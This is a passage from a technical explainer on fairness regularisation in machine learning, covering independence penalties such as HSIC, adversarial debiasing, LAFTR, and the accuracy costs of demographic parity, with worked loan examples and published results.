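A better argument for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is that its gradient still pulls the groups together when their scores are far apart relative to the kernel's width. At that distance k₀₁ is almost zero, so the squared MMD is near its maximum and its slope vanishes, while the logarithm of k₀₁ keeps changing. This advantage is smaller when the median heuristic sets the kernel's width, because the heuristic widens the kernel when the groups are far apart. Near parity the two penalties behave similarly, because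 the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is then roughly the squared MMD divided by the average similarity. The method's good results in the experiments of Liu and colleagues are evidence that does not depend on the inequality.

### More than two groups

The soft gap is a difference between two averages, so it needs some adaptation when S has many values and has no obvious meaning when S is continuous. Measures of dependence extend to these cases more easily. The prejudice remover's formula works for any number of groups, as long as each has enough people to give a reliable average. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, builds on it with a mutual-information penalty for tasks with several classes and for intersectional groups, which combine attributes such as race and sex.

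HSIC needs only a suitable kernel on S. *FairSplit* represents a many-valued attribute as a list with a 1 for the person's group and 0 elsewhere, then applies a linear kernel. If the kernel on the other variable is also linear, HSIC is the sum of that variable's squared covariances with each group's 0/1 indicator. Pérez-Suay and colleagues use HSIC with several sensitive variables at once, including a continuous one in a simulated example.

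The choice of kernel on S only scales the penalty when S is binary, but otherwise it affects what the penalty can detect. Suppose a lender gives middle-aged applicants higher scores than both the young and the old. Scores may then have no covariance with age, and a linear kernel on age gives an HSIC of zero. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) points out that a Gaussian kernel on the sensitive attribute can detect such patterns but requires building the full table of pairs.

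A similar gap can open between combinations of attributes. If a bank approves 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of white women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race. A penalty that treats sex and race separately does not detect this gap. Liu and colleagues write that their penalty can either be summed over the attributes or applied to their combination as a single attribute. The combined version would detect the gap, but it needs larger batches because it estimates score distributions for smaller groups.

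## How does adversarial debiasing work?

Independence penalties measure the link between scores and group with a formula the developer chooses in advance. Adversarial debiasing replaces the formula with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the sensitive attribute S from what the main model computes. If the adversary's predictions are better than chance, the main model's output depends on S, and training changes the main model to make them less accurate.

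Researchers usually call the main model the predictor. The adversary's weights move to lower the adversary's cross-entropy on S. The predictor's weights move to lower

accuracy loss − λ × adversary's loss

The two updates usually alternate, one batch at a time. This set-up comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

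### What the best adversary measures

Suppose the predictor stays fixed and the adversary receives only the score f. For each score, the adversary outputs a probability q for each group. Let P be the true shares of the groups among people with that score. The adversary's cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

adversary's loss = H(S | f) + average KL divergence of q from P

H(S | f) is the uncertainty about S that remains once the score is known. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals P. The best possible adversary therefore outputs the true shares, and its loss is H(S | f). Since mutual information is the amount by which knowing the score reduces uncertainty about S,

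best adversary's loss = H(S) − I(f; S)

H(S) depends only on the group sizes, so the predictor cannot change it. Against the best adversary, the predictor in effect minimises the accuracy loss plus λ times the mutual information between its scores and S. The mutual information term is an independence penalty, and the prejudice remover approximates a version of it.

A weaker adversary has a higher loss, so subtracting its loss from H(S) understates the mutual information. The table shows this for the eight loan applicants, where H(S) is 0.693 nats.

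| Adversary | Lowest loss it can reach | Information about S it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0.693 | 0 |
| Logistic regression on the score | 0.606 | 0.087 |
| Receives only the yes-or-no decision | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| Any function of the score | 0.347 | 0.347 |

The adversary in the last row identifies the groups of A, C, F and G with certainty because nobody in the other group has the same score. This is a coincidence of having only eight people, so training against this adversary would do little for future applicants. An adversary can be too flexible for the amount of data, as well as too weak.

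### The predictor's update

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, describe a version in which the adversary receives the predictor's output. At each step they compute two gradients with respect to the predictor's weights: g, the gradient of the accuracy loss, and h, the gradient of the adversary's loss. The predictor's weights then move a small step against

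g − proj(g) − αh

Here proj(g) is the part of g that points along h, and α is a weight that plays the role of λ.

Suppose a predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 2) and h = (1, 0). A small step of size ε against g would improve accuracy but also lower the adversary's loss, making S easier to guess. The part of g along h is (1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 2), a direction that has no immediate effect on the adversary. With α = 0.5, the last term subtracts a further (0.5, 0), giving (−0.5, 2). A step against that vector lowers the accuracy loss by 3.5ε and raises the adversary's loss by 0.5ε.

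Without the projection, the step would go against (0.5, 2), lowering the accuracy loss by 4.5ε but also lowering the adversary's loss by 0.5ε, despite the adversarial term. The adversarial term is also necessary, because with the projection alone, nothing would push the adversary's loss up, and small-batch noise would probably let it drift down.

The rule has two side effects. It subtracts the projection whatever its sign, so if g were (−1, 2), it would discard a part of the accuracy gradient that made S harder to guess. More importantly, what remains of g is perpendicular to h, so the two parts of the update can never cancel, and the update is zero only when both original gradients are zero. If parity reduces accuracy, a predictor that reaches parity still has a non-zero accuracy gradient, which moves it away from parity again. Training therefore converges only if the developer shrinks the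 steps.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if both networks converge, the adversary gains no advantage from the predictor's output. If the adversary is also optimal, the predictor satisfies demographic parity. But the proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, and they acknowledge that neural networks mostly violate this assumption.

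### Why the adversary needs the label for equalized odds

An adversary that receives only the score enforces demographic parity, and it penalises even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. In the mortgage example, people with long careers make up 91% of those who repay and 69% of those who do not. A perfect score would therefore help the adversary guess the group, so training would push the score away from the true outcomes.

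For equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary the true label Y. The adversary can then learn the 91% and 69% from Y alone, and a score that predicts Y perfectly gives it no further information about S. The best adversary's loss is now H(S | Y) − I(f; S | Y), so training removes only the information about S that the score carries beyond the label. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with Y = 1.

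Their adversary for this task multiplies the logit of the score by a learned factor of at least 1, then passes the result through a sigmoid. With a factor of 10, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The adversary can therefore approximate the thresholded decision, and the developer does not have to choose the steepness, as they would with a scaled sigmoid.

### The Adult experiment

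Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000, with sex as S and equalized odds as the goal. Adding the adversary reduced both gaps on the test set to about one percentage point or less and lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| Rate | Model | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Unconstrained | 55.1% | 63.3% | 8.2 |
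| True positive | Adversarial | 55.4% | 56.5% | 1.1 |
| False positive | Unconstrained | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.7 |
| False positive | Adversarial | 6.5% | 7.0% | 0.5 |

The adversarial model correctly identified only two more high-earning women than the unconstrained model and 222 fewer high-earning men, so it closed the true positive gap almost entirely by doing worse for men. It closed most of the false positive gap by wrongly classifying 313 women as high earners, up from 120. The difference in positive decision rates between men and women fell only from 17 to 10 percentage points, which is consistent with a method that aims at equalized odds and does not correct for differences in base rates.

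Neither remaining gap is statistically significant. But the test set contains only 590 high-earning women, so a four-point gap in true positive rates could also have been statistically insignificant.

Before tuning, many models ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. The researchers fixed this by increasing α with the square root of the number of steps and decreasing the step size in inverse proportion to the number of steps. They warn that poor settings make training diverge quickly.

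The adversary's design may have contributed to the problem. As printed, its formula combines the sharpened score with the label but has no term for the label alone. When the sharpened score is near zero, the adversary's guess is therefore the same for both labels. Among people the final model classified as low earners, men were 84% of those who earned more than $50,000 and 61% of those who did not. An adversary that cannot represent this difference may learn to use the score as a substitute for the label, which would push the predictor towards demographic parity.

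In a simulated example by Zhang and colleagues, the predictor receives S and one other feature, u, which is on average one unit higher in group 1. The unconstrained model scores people on 0.7u + 0.7S. The model trained for demographic parity uses 0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6, which subtracts the average difference between the groups. Kamishima and colleagues' simulation produced a similar group-specific correction.

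### Gradient reversal

A simpler way to train the two networks is gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 to help networks handle data from a new source. A layer between the predictor and the adversary leaves its input unchanged during the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. One ordinary training step then pushes the adversary's weights to lower its loss and the weights below the layer to raise it.

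The predictor's weights move against g − λh, with no projection. In the two-weight example, any λ below 1 still makes the guessing easier on that step. The advantage is that the two terms can cancel, so training can settle at a point where any small change in the weights changes the predictor's loss by λ times as much as it changes the adversary's loss. Varying λ therefore gives a trade-off curve, as it does for a gap or independence penalty.

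### Adversaries inside the network

The adversary can also receive the values in one of the network's hidden layers, called a representation. As with an HSIC penalty on embeddings, the aim is to make every score computed from the representation independent of S. If this works, a hospital could share the representation with outside developers without supervising what they train on it.

Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied this idea to fairness in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. An encoder turns each person's features into a representation, from which a predictor estimates Y, an adversary guesses S, and a decoder reconstructs the original features. The decoder matters when others will reuse the representation, because without it, training can discard information that the current task does not need.

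They compared the method with an earlier one that assigns people to clusters chosen to reveal little about S. They tested both on Adult and on hospital records of about 100,000 diabetes patients, with race as S. For each method they ran 100 random settings on each of five data splits and ranked the models by accuracy minus a multiple of the demographic parity gap. The adversarial method did better at every multiple they tried on both datasets, though on the diabetes data the advantage was significant only for multiples up to about 2.

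*Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where developers know S for only a few people. With gradient reversal, the adversary can train on that small sample while the predictor trains on everyone. In most of the tests on Adult, knowing the sex of 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, was enough to significantly affect the gaps.

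The composition of the adversary's training sample also determines which fairness definition the method enforces. Training the adversary only on high earners encourages equal true positive rates, and training it only on low earners encourages equal false positive rates. The experiments matched this prediction. Beutel and colleagues link samples containing both labels to demographic parity, but that holds only if the sample keeps the population's base rates. With equal numbers in all four combinations of S and label, the label would be independent of S, and a perfect predictor would incur no penalty. This may be why their sample with equal numbers of high and low earners reduced every gap they measured.

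Balancing the sample by sex made the effect much stronger and the results more consistent across runs, at a greater cost in accuracy.

### LAFTR and its bound on the gap

Madras and colleagues call their method LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. It replaces the adversary's cross-entropy with an objective that gives each group equal weight. If a is the adversary's guess, between 0 and 1, that a person belongs to group 1, the adversary maximises

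(average of 1 − a in group 0) + (average of a in group 1) − 1

The objective is 1 if every guess is certain and correct, and 0 if the guesses are unrelated to S. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and the objective sums the corresponding averages for the four combinations of group and label. CFair, a related method that *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) uses as a baseline, instead trains a separate adversary for each label.

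The best adversary's objective is an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on the representation. Suppose a classifier approves group 0 more often than group 1. An adversary could guess "group 0" for everyone the classifier approves and "group 1" for everyone it refuses. For the loan applicants, these guesses would be right for 3/4 of each group, so the objective would be 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which equals the demographic parity gap. The best adversary does at least as well, so its objective is at least as large as the gap.

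If the adversary receives only the model's decisions, the best objective value it can reach equals the gap between groups, so adversarial training reduces to a gap penalty. Madras and colleagues therefore prefer to give the adversary the whole representation.

"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" tested whether fairness transfers to new tasks, using insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with S indicating whether a patient was over 70. In its method, LAFTR, an encoder was trained with an equalized odds adversary and then frozen, and ordinary classifiers were trained on its output for ten new tasks, such as predicting claims for a particular type of illness. LAFTR had the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of the ten tasks, and on average its gap was about 20% smaller than that of a model trained directly on the new task. An adversary that received only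 the predictor's output and the label did about as well as a gap penalty, and neither reliably transferred fairness to new tasks.

The adversary's objective also matters when one group is small. Madras and colleagues give an example in which group 1 is 5% of the population and the representation is a single bit, equal to 1 for 40% of group 1 and 3% of group 0. An adversary trained with cross-entropy gives group 1 a probability of at most about 41%. If its predictions are rounded to yes or no, it always predicts group 0, and the representation appears to contain no information about group membership. The group-normalised objective reaches 0.37, the difference between the two groups' rates.

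The rounding makes cross-entropy look worse than it is. Without it, the best adversary's loss is about 0.03 nats below H(S), so the dependence is still visible. The signal is small because group 1 is small, which is also why HSIC gives a weak signal for small groups. On Adult, the group-normalised objective gave better accuracy than cross-entropy when the demographic parity gap was small, but it can be harder to optimise with gradients.

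The representation mainly satisfies the fairness definition that the adversary targets. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports that LAFTR trained on Adult for demographic parity had a parity gap of 0.03 and an equalized odds gap of 0.24. When it was trained for equalized odds, the parity gap was 0.13 and the equalized odds gap was 0.07. LAFTR's objective covers only a binary sensitive attribute S, whereas the adversary of Zhang and colleagues can predict a continuous attribute by regression.

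### When the adversary is not good enough

Every guarantee so far assumes the best possible adversary. In practice, the adversary is a network of limited size that has trained for only a few steps since the predictor last changed. Its loss exceeds H(S | f) by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of S given f and its predicted distribution. The predictor can raise that loss by removing information about S or by encoding it in a form the current adversary does not detect, and the training log looks the same in either case.

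An adversary that is too accurate gives the predictor too little gradient to learn from. The gradient it passes back for each person is proportional to one minus the probability it assigns to their true group, so it is largest for people whose group the adversary gets wrong. Loan applicants A and D both belong to group 0, but the logistic regression adversary gives A an 81% chance of belonging to it and D only 25%. The factor is therefore 0.19 for A and 0.75 for D. If the adversary identified everyone's group with near certainty, every gradient would be close to zero when the model was most unfair.

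Edwards and Storkey note that a strong adversary gives weak gradients and a poor one gives uninformative gradients. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the rest of the model when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much demographic information remains in a network's representation after adversarial training. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to train against an adversary that predicted the race, gender or age group of the tweet's author from the representation. The race labels were inferred from location and dialect. The data were balanced, so chance was 50%, and the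 adversary's accuracy ended up near that. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the attribute from the representations of the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
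| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race and very little about gender or age. On new tweets, the classifier for race in the sentiment task did even better, at 59.7%. The network had not hidden the attribute even in its training data, since the researchers found that new classifiers could recover it there too. They conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that developers should check it with a separately trained classifier.

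How much the remaining group information matters for group fairness depends on who uses the representation. If a classifier predicts group membership from the representation with 56% accuracy on balanced groups, using its predictions as decisions would produce a demographic parity gap of 0.12. At 63.1% accuracy, the gap would be 0.26. A predictor trained for sentiment may have a much smaller gap. A developer who needs only fair decisions from one model can measure its gap directly, but a developer who shares the representation cannot rely on the adversary's apparent failure to predict group membership, because other users could create gaps like those above.

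LAFTR shows a similar pattern. In the insurance data, a new network given LAFTR's representation could still identify the patients over 70 with 76.1% accuracy. The accuracy was 78.7% with a representation trained without a fairness objective, and always guessing the larger group would be about 74% accurate.

### Stronger adversaries and added penalties

One possible remedy is a stronger adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units instead of 300, larger values of λ, and several adversaries trained together from different random starting weights. Each approach helped in some cases, but none was best in every case or removed the attribute completely. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary improved on the original, and using five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%.

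Strengthening the adversary also made training less stable. At λ = 5, the sentiment predictor never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. When the researchers made sentiment correlate with race in the training data, larger adversaries removed less information about race. A new classifier predicted race with 60.6% accuracy after training with the standard adversary and up to 69.4% with a larger one. Using five adversaries lowered this to 58.6%.

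*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) uses dampening to steady the interaction between the networks and stacking to remove more information about the sensitive attribute S. It also warns that a representation trained against a weak adversary may still reveal S to a strong one.

Other researchers keep the adversary and add a simple penalty that does not depend on it. In *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (December 2025) trained a network to set individual prices for the users of a Slovak social network, with gender as S. They applied an adversary to the network's representation of each user and penalized the difference between the average prices for men and women. They added the penalty because adversarial training is unstable and may not converge, which could leave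 a retailer in breach of pricing rules.

They trained the model with and without each part, using simulated demand and two samples of users.

| Training | Price gap, sample 1 | Price gap, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.80 | 1.65 |
| Adversary only | 3.41 | 1.03 |
| Penalty only | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The penalty produced most of the reduction in the gap shown in the table, which is unsurprising because it targets that gap directly. The adversary reduced the gap further, though on the second sample the difference between 0.25 and 0.14 is within the noise of five runs. In the first sample, average profit per customer was 10.85 with both the penalty and the adversary, and 11.08 with neither.

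In November 2026, three of the same researchers used a similar combination in *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026), which trains networks to choose among treatments. Fairness here means that each group has the same chance of receiving each treatment. They prove that at the game's global optimum the last hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups, so any decision based on that layer is fair. They note that instability may keep training from reaching this optimum, so they also penalize the squared covariance between the network's outputs and S, which amounts to a squared gap penalty.

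The combined method was tested on intensive-care records, a marketing campaign and a stroke trial. Compared with an earlier method that relies on an adversary alone for fairness, it had a smaller gap in treatment rates on the two medical datasets (0.012 against 0.026, and 0.037 against 0.058) but a larger one on the marketing data (0.048 against 0.031). Removing either part of the combination increased the gap on both datasets where this was tested.

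Their tuning results on the marketing data show why the penalty is easier to use. As the penalty's weight rose from 0.01 to 10, the gap fell steadily to about 0.02, with some loss in outcomes at the highest weights. With the adversary, the gap was smallest at a weight of 0.05 and generally grew at higher weights. The researchers suggest that a heavier weight makes adversarial training more unstable.

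## What does each method measure that the others miss?

Chen, Qian and their colleagues combined an adversary with a penalty on the gap between groups' average prices, mainly because adversarial training is unstable, but the two parts also measure different things. The penalty is zero whenever those averages are equal, while the adversary can respond to any difference it can learn.

One definition covers both. Take a function h of the score, average it over group 0 and over group 1, and subtract. If the score is independent of S, the difference is zero for every h. The size of the largest difference within some class of functions H therefore measures dependence on S:

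distance = max over h in H of |average of h(f(x)) in group 0 − average of h(f(x)) in group 1|

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study quantities of this form, known as integral probability metrics. Madras and colleagues call each h a test. The class H decides what the distance can detect:

- If H contains only the score itself, the distance is the soft gap.
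- If H contains a step at every possible threshold, it is the largest gap in approval rates at any threshold, known as the Kolmogorov distance.
- If H contains the smooth functions that a kernel defines, up to a fixed size, it is the MMD, the distance behind HSIC.
- If H contains every yes-or-no function, it is the total variation distance, which the best possible LAFTR adversary reaches.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove that the distance is the negative of the lowest risk a classifier can reach when guessing the group with functions in H. A gap penalty is therefore an adversary that can only output the score itself, and HSIC is an adversary whose optimal output has a closed-form formula.

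An adversary trained with cross-entropy does not fit the definition exactly, but it fails in the same cases. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a concept from a network's features, proves that if every group has the same average features, no linear predictor of the group can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on each group is at least its loss at that group's average features. Those averages are identical here, so the predictor does no better than giving the same output for everyone. The converse also holds for cross-entropy. An adversary ends in a linear layer, so if the features entering that layer are fixed, it can beat a constant guess exactly when at least one of them has a different average in the two groups.

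### Equal averages, unequal decisions

Chuang and Mroueh give an extreme example in their appendix. In group 0, 60% of people score 1 and the rest score 0. In group 1, everyone scores 0.6. Both averages are 0.6, so the soft gap is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 60% of group 0 and all of group 1.

The paper proposes averaging the hard gap over the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The gap is 0.4 at the six thresholds up to 0.6, and 0.6 at the other three, where the bank refuses everyone in group 1. The average is 4.2/9, or 0.47, although the paper gives 0.5.

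The table applies each fairness term to this example, with groups of equal size. The units differ, so the main thing to compare is whether each value is zero.

| Fairness term | Functions of the score it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Soft gap | The score itself | 0 |
| Prejudice remover | The score itself | 0 |
| HSIC, linear kernels | The score itself | 0 |
| Logistic regression adversary, cross-entropy | Straight lines | 0 nats |
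| Adversary given only the decision at 0.5 | One step | 0.164 nats |
| Single ReLU unit | Lines with one bend | 0.24 |
| Single sigmoid unit, LAFTR objective | S-curves of any steepness | 0.60 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel of width 0.5 on scores | Smooth curves | 0.020 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, same kernel | Smooth curves | 0.39 |
| Fully flexible adversary, cross-entropy | Any function | 0.693 nats |

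The prejudice remover, as Kamishima and colleagues define it, is zero here because each group's average equals the overall average of 0.6, which makes every logarithm in the penalty ln 1. A network with these scores would get no fairness gradient from any of the first three penalties.

HSIC with a Gaussian kernel does detect the difference. The average similarity of scores is 1 within group 1, 0.585 within group 0 and 0.630 between the groups. The squared MMD is therefore 1 + 0.585 − 2 × 0.630 ≈ 0.324, and dividing by 16 gives an HSIC of 0.020. The MMD is the difference between the two groups' averages of a hump-shaped function, which equals 0.65 at a score of 0.6, 0.13 at a score of 1 and 0.01 at a score of 0. The function averages 0.65 in group 1 and 0.08 in group 0, so the MMD is 0.57.

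The logistic regression adversary stays at chance because its predicted probability of group 1 can only rise or only fall as the score increases, and it would need to peak at 0.6. If it treats high scores as a sign of group 0, it gains on the people who score 1 and loses as much on those who score 0. A flexible adversary can learn that a score of 0.6 always means group 1, so it identifies everyone's group and reaches the maximum of 0.693 nats.

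A score that is at chance in cross-entropy can still help someone guess the group. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that groups with equal averages can still differ in how a linear score ranks them. Here, a random member of group 0 outscores a random member of group 1 60% of the time. Someone who guessed "group 0" for every score above 0.8 would be correct for 80% of people. So the claim in *LEACE* that every linear classifier on such features satisfies statistical parity can be true only of average outputs, not of thresholded decisions.

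The sigmoid row shows that the adversary's objective matters as well as its architecture. *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (2022) uses a single sigmoid unit and compares its average output in the two groups. When the input is a single score, a steep sigmoid is almost a threshold, so the largest difference in average output is the largest approval gap, 0.6. The logistic regression adversary is also a single sigmoid unit, but it detects no difference between the groups because its objective is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes about the people who score 0.

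What a method can detect therefore depends more on the functions it covers than on its family. A weak adversary and HSIC with a linear kernel have the same blind spot as gap regularization, but an adversary with one bend in its function does not. When a paper reports that "HSIC" or "adversarial debiasing" worked, the reader needs to know which kernel or network it used.

### Why not use the largest class?

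A larger function class detects more but makes the metric harder to estimate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and overfitting, and add that computation also gets harder as the class grows.

Total variation is the extreme case. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that its sample estimate may not approach the true value, however large the sample. If no two people have the same score, some function perfectly separates the two groups in the sample, even when the model is fair. A fully flexible adversary overfits for the same reason.

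Kernels limit the class of functions by favouring smooth ones. A wide Gaussian kernel compares little more than the averages, because a difference in averages contributes to the squared MMD in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the kernel width, while a difference in spread contributes in proportion to 1/σ⁴. In the example, widening the kernel from 0.5 to 1 lowers the squared MMD from 0.324 to 0.035, and widening it to 3 lowers it to 0.0005.

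*Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007) bounds the error of estimating HSIC from a sample. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but its constant is large. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the error is below 0.02, the full HSIC value in the example, requires about 590,000 people. Real errors are usually much smaller than such worst-case bounds, so the large sample requirement limits what can be guaranteed more than it limits the method in practice.

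Park and colleagues propose a middle course, a single ReLU unit, which outputs zero below some point and rises in a straight line above it. In the example, the best such function counts only the part of each score above 0.6, and averages 0.24 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. Park and colleagues prove that the resulting distance between the groups is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and that its estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, regardless of the number of dimensions.

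The Wasserstein distance is harder to estimate for a representation with many dimensions than for a single score. It is defined over all functions with a slope of at most 1, and Park and colleagues cite an estimation error that shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)) for n people in d ≥ 2 dimensions. With a representation of 64 numbers, going from 1,000 people to a million would reduce that error by only 10%, while the error of the ReLU distance would fall by 97%.

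The ReLU distance gives a weaker guarantee for later users of a representation. Park and colleagues bound the difference in average output between groups for any smooth model built on top of it. For a model that is only mildly smooth (β = 1 in their notation), the bound grows with the distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3), where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. Making the distance 100 times smaller therefore makes the bound 10 times smaller for a single score, but only 13% smaller for 64 dimensions. Much smoother models get a better bound, but the theorem does not cover yes-or-no decisions because a threshold is not smooth.

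### Differences within each label

A method can compare groups using a large class of functions and still miss differences between people with the same task label. He et al. studied this in image embeddings from which they had removed a sensitive attribute by equalising the groups' average features. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, and in every model a classifier could still detect the sensitive attribute among images with the same task label.

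They found the same pattern in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After the removal, a classifier given only the embeddings predicted the attribute less well than one given only the diagnosis. This did not show that the removal had succeeded, because among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings could still be used to predict who had a tube.

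He et al. prove that when the label and the attribute are related, the groups' feature averages cannot match both overall and within each label unless the features lose all linear information about the label. This is the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. No class of functions resolves it, so the developer has to choose between the two definitions first.

### The methods side by side

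| | Gap regularization | Prejudice remover | HSIC, Gaussian kernel | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it matches | Average scores | Average scores | Whole distributions | Whatever the adversary can distinguish |
| Where it usually applies | Score | Score | Score or representation | Score or representation |
| Cost per batch of n people | Group averages | Group averages | Two n × n tables | Training a second network |
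| What to tune | λ | λ | λ and kernel width | λ, network size, learning rates, update schedule |
| Many groups | Needs a rule for combining gaps | Same formula | Same formula, with a kernel on S | One output per group |
| What a value of zero guarantees | Equal average scores | Equal average scores | Equal approval rates at every threshold | The same, but only for the best possible adversary |

The guarantees in the last row hold for the whole population and for demographic parity.

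HSIC also gives a weak signal for small groups when the attribute has many values. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) shows that with several groups, HSIC becomes a weighted sum of MMDs. If the kernel on S only records whether two people share a group, each term compares one group with the whole population, and its weight is the square of the group's share. A group with half the population has a weight of 0.25, and one with 2% has 0.0004. A model could therefore treat the small group very differently while barely increasing the penalty. A gap penalty on the largest difference between any two groups avoids this, but the average for a small group is noisy.

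With a continuous attribute such as age, a batch may contain only one person with each exact value. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) measures the distance between the people with each value and the whole population, then averages over the values. It estimates the distribution at each age by giving more weight to people of similar ages. The developer has to choose how wide an age range to include and which class of functions to use.

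### Fair at one threshold or at all of them?

Matching the groups' whole score distributions keeps their approval rates equal when the threshold changes. Li and colleagues note that a model can predict equal average incomes for men and women and still place only one gender in the top 10%. Large gaps can also arise with more ordinary scores than those in the first example. Suppose two equally large groups have roughly normal scores with an average of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves half of each group. At 0.8, it approves 0.1% of the first and 6.7% of the second, so 98% of the people it approves come from the second group.

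This protection can make scores less accurate, because the data may predict outcomes better for one group than for another. Suppose that half of group 0 has a 90% chance of repaying and half has a 10% chance, while in group 1 the chances are 70% and 30%. An accurate model gives exactly these scores. At a threshold of 0.5, it approves half of each group and classifies 80% of people correctly. The soft gap is zero, so gap regularization does not change the model.

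HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would penalise these scores, and a heavy penalty might push them to 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 would stay the same, but the cross-entropy would rise from 0.47 to 0.50, and a score of 0.8 would mean a 90% chance of repaying in one group and 70% in the other. If the bank later raised its threshold to 0.75, the original model would approve nobody from group 1, while the adjusted model would approve half of each group, including people in group 1 whose true chance of repaying is below 75%.

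Chuang and Mroueh's example is a more severe case of the same problem. An accurate model would produce its scores if 60% of each group repaid, and the data showed exactly who would repay in group 0 but gave no information about who would in group 1. One way to match the distributions is to give everyone a score of 0.6, which lowers accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 80% to 60%. Better data about group 1 would reduce the difference between the distributions without discarding the model's information about group 0.

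A bank with one fixed threshold gains little from matching the groups' whole score distributions, because it can check the hard gap at that threshold directly. The stronger requirement makes more sense when the threshold may change, when the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, or when other organisations will use the scores for decisions the developer cannot foresee.

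## Which method gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness in experiments?

No method gives the best balance in every experiment. On tabular data, the gap penalty, the prejudice remover and HSIC reach similar combinations of accuracy and fairness once all three are tuned, and their ranking changes with the dataset, the batch size and the definition of fairness. Adversarial debiasing is the least predictable method when trained from scratch on one dataset, though it was more stable in a 2026 experiment with a small pretrained model. Every method tested lost far more accuracy to reach parity on photographs of faces than on tabular data.

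### A floor under a fair model's errors

Some inaccuracy is unavoidable when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2022), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under exact demographic parity

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' base rates. For yes-or-no decisions the proof is short. Suppose the model approves a share *a* of each group. In group 0 a share p₀ deserves approval, so at least |a − p₀| of its members must get the wrong decision. In group 1 the figure is at least |a − p₁|. No value of *a* is close to both base rates, and the two distances always add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|. If the model leaves a parity gap of *g*, the same reasoning lowers the floor to |p₀ − p₁| − g.

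In the Adult dataset, about 11% of women and 31% of men earn more than $50,000, so under demographic parity the error rates for the two sexes must sum to at least 0.20. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which is 10% here. Overall accuracy falls least when the errors are in the smaller group. Women are about a third of the dataset, so a model that predicted every income correctly could be changed to satisfy parity with about 93.5% accuracy by also predicting high income for some low-earning women, equal to 20% of all women.

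Real models on Adult are much less accurate than that. The unconstrained logistic regression that Zhang and colleagues trained is wrong about roughly 7% of women and 17% of men, and these error rates add up to nearly 0.25. That sum is already above the floor, so the bound alone does not force this model to lose any accuracy. The bound does rule out a near-perfect fair model, and it constrains models more as their predictions improve.

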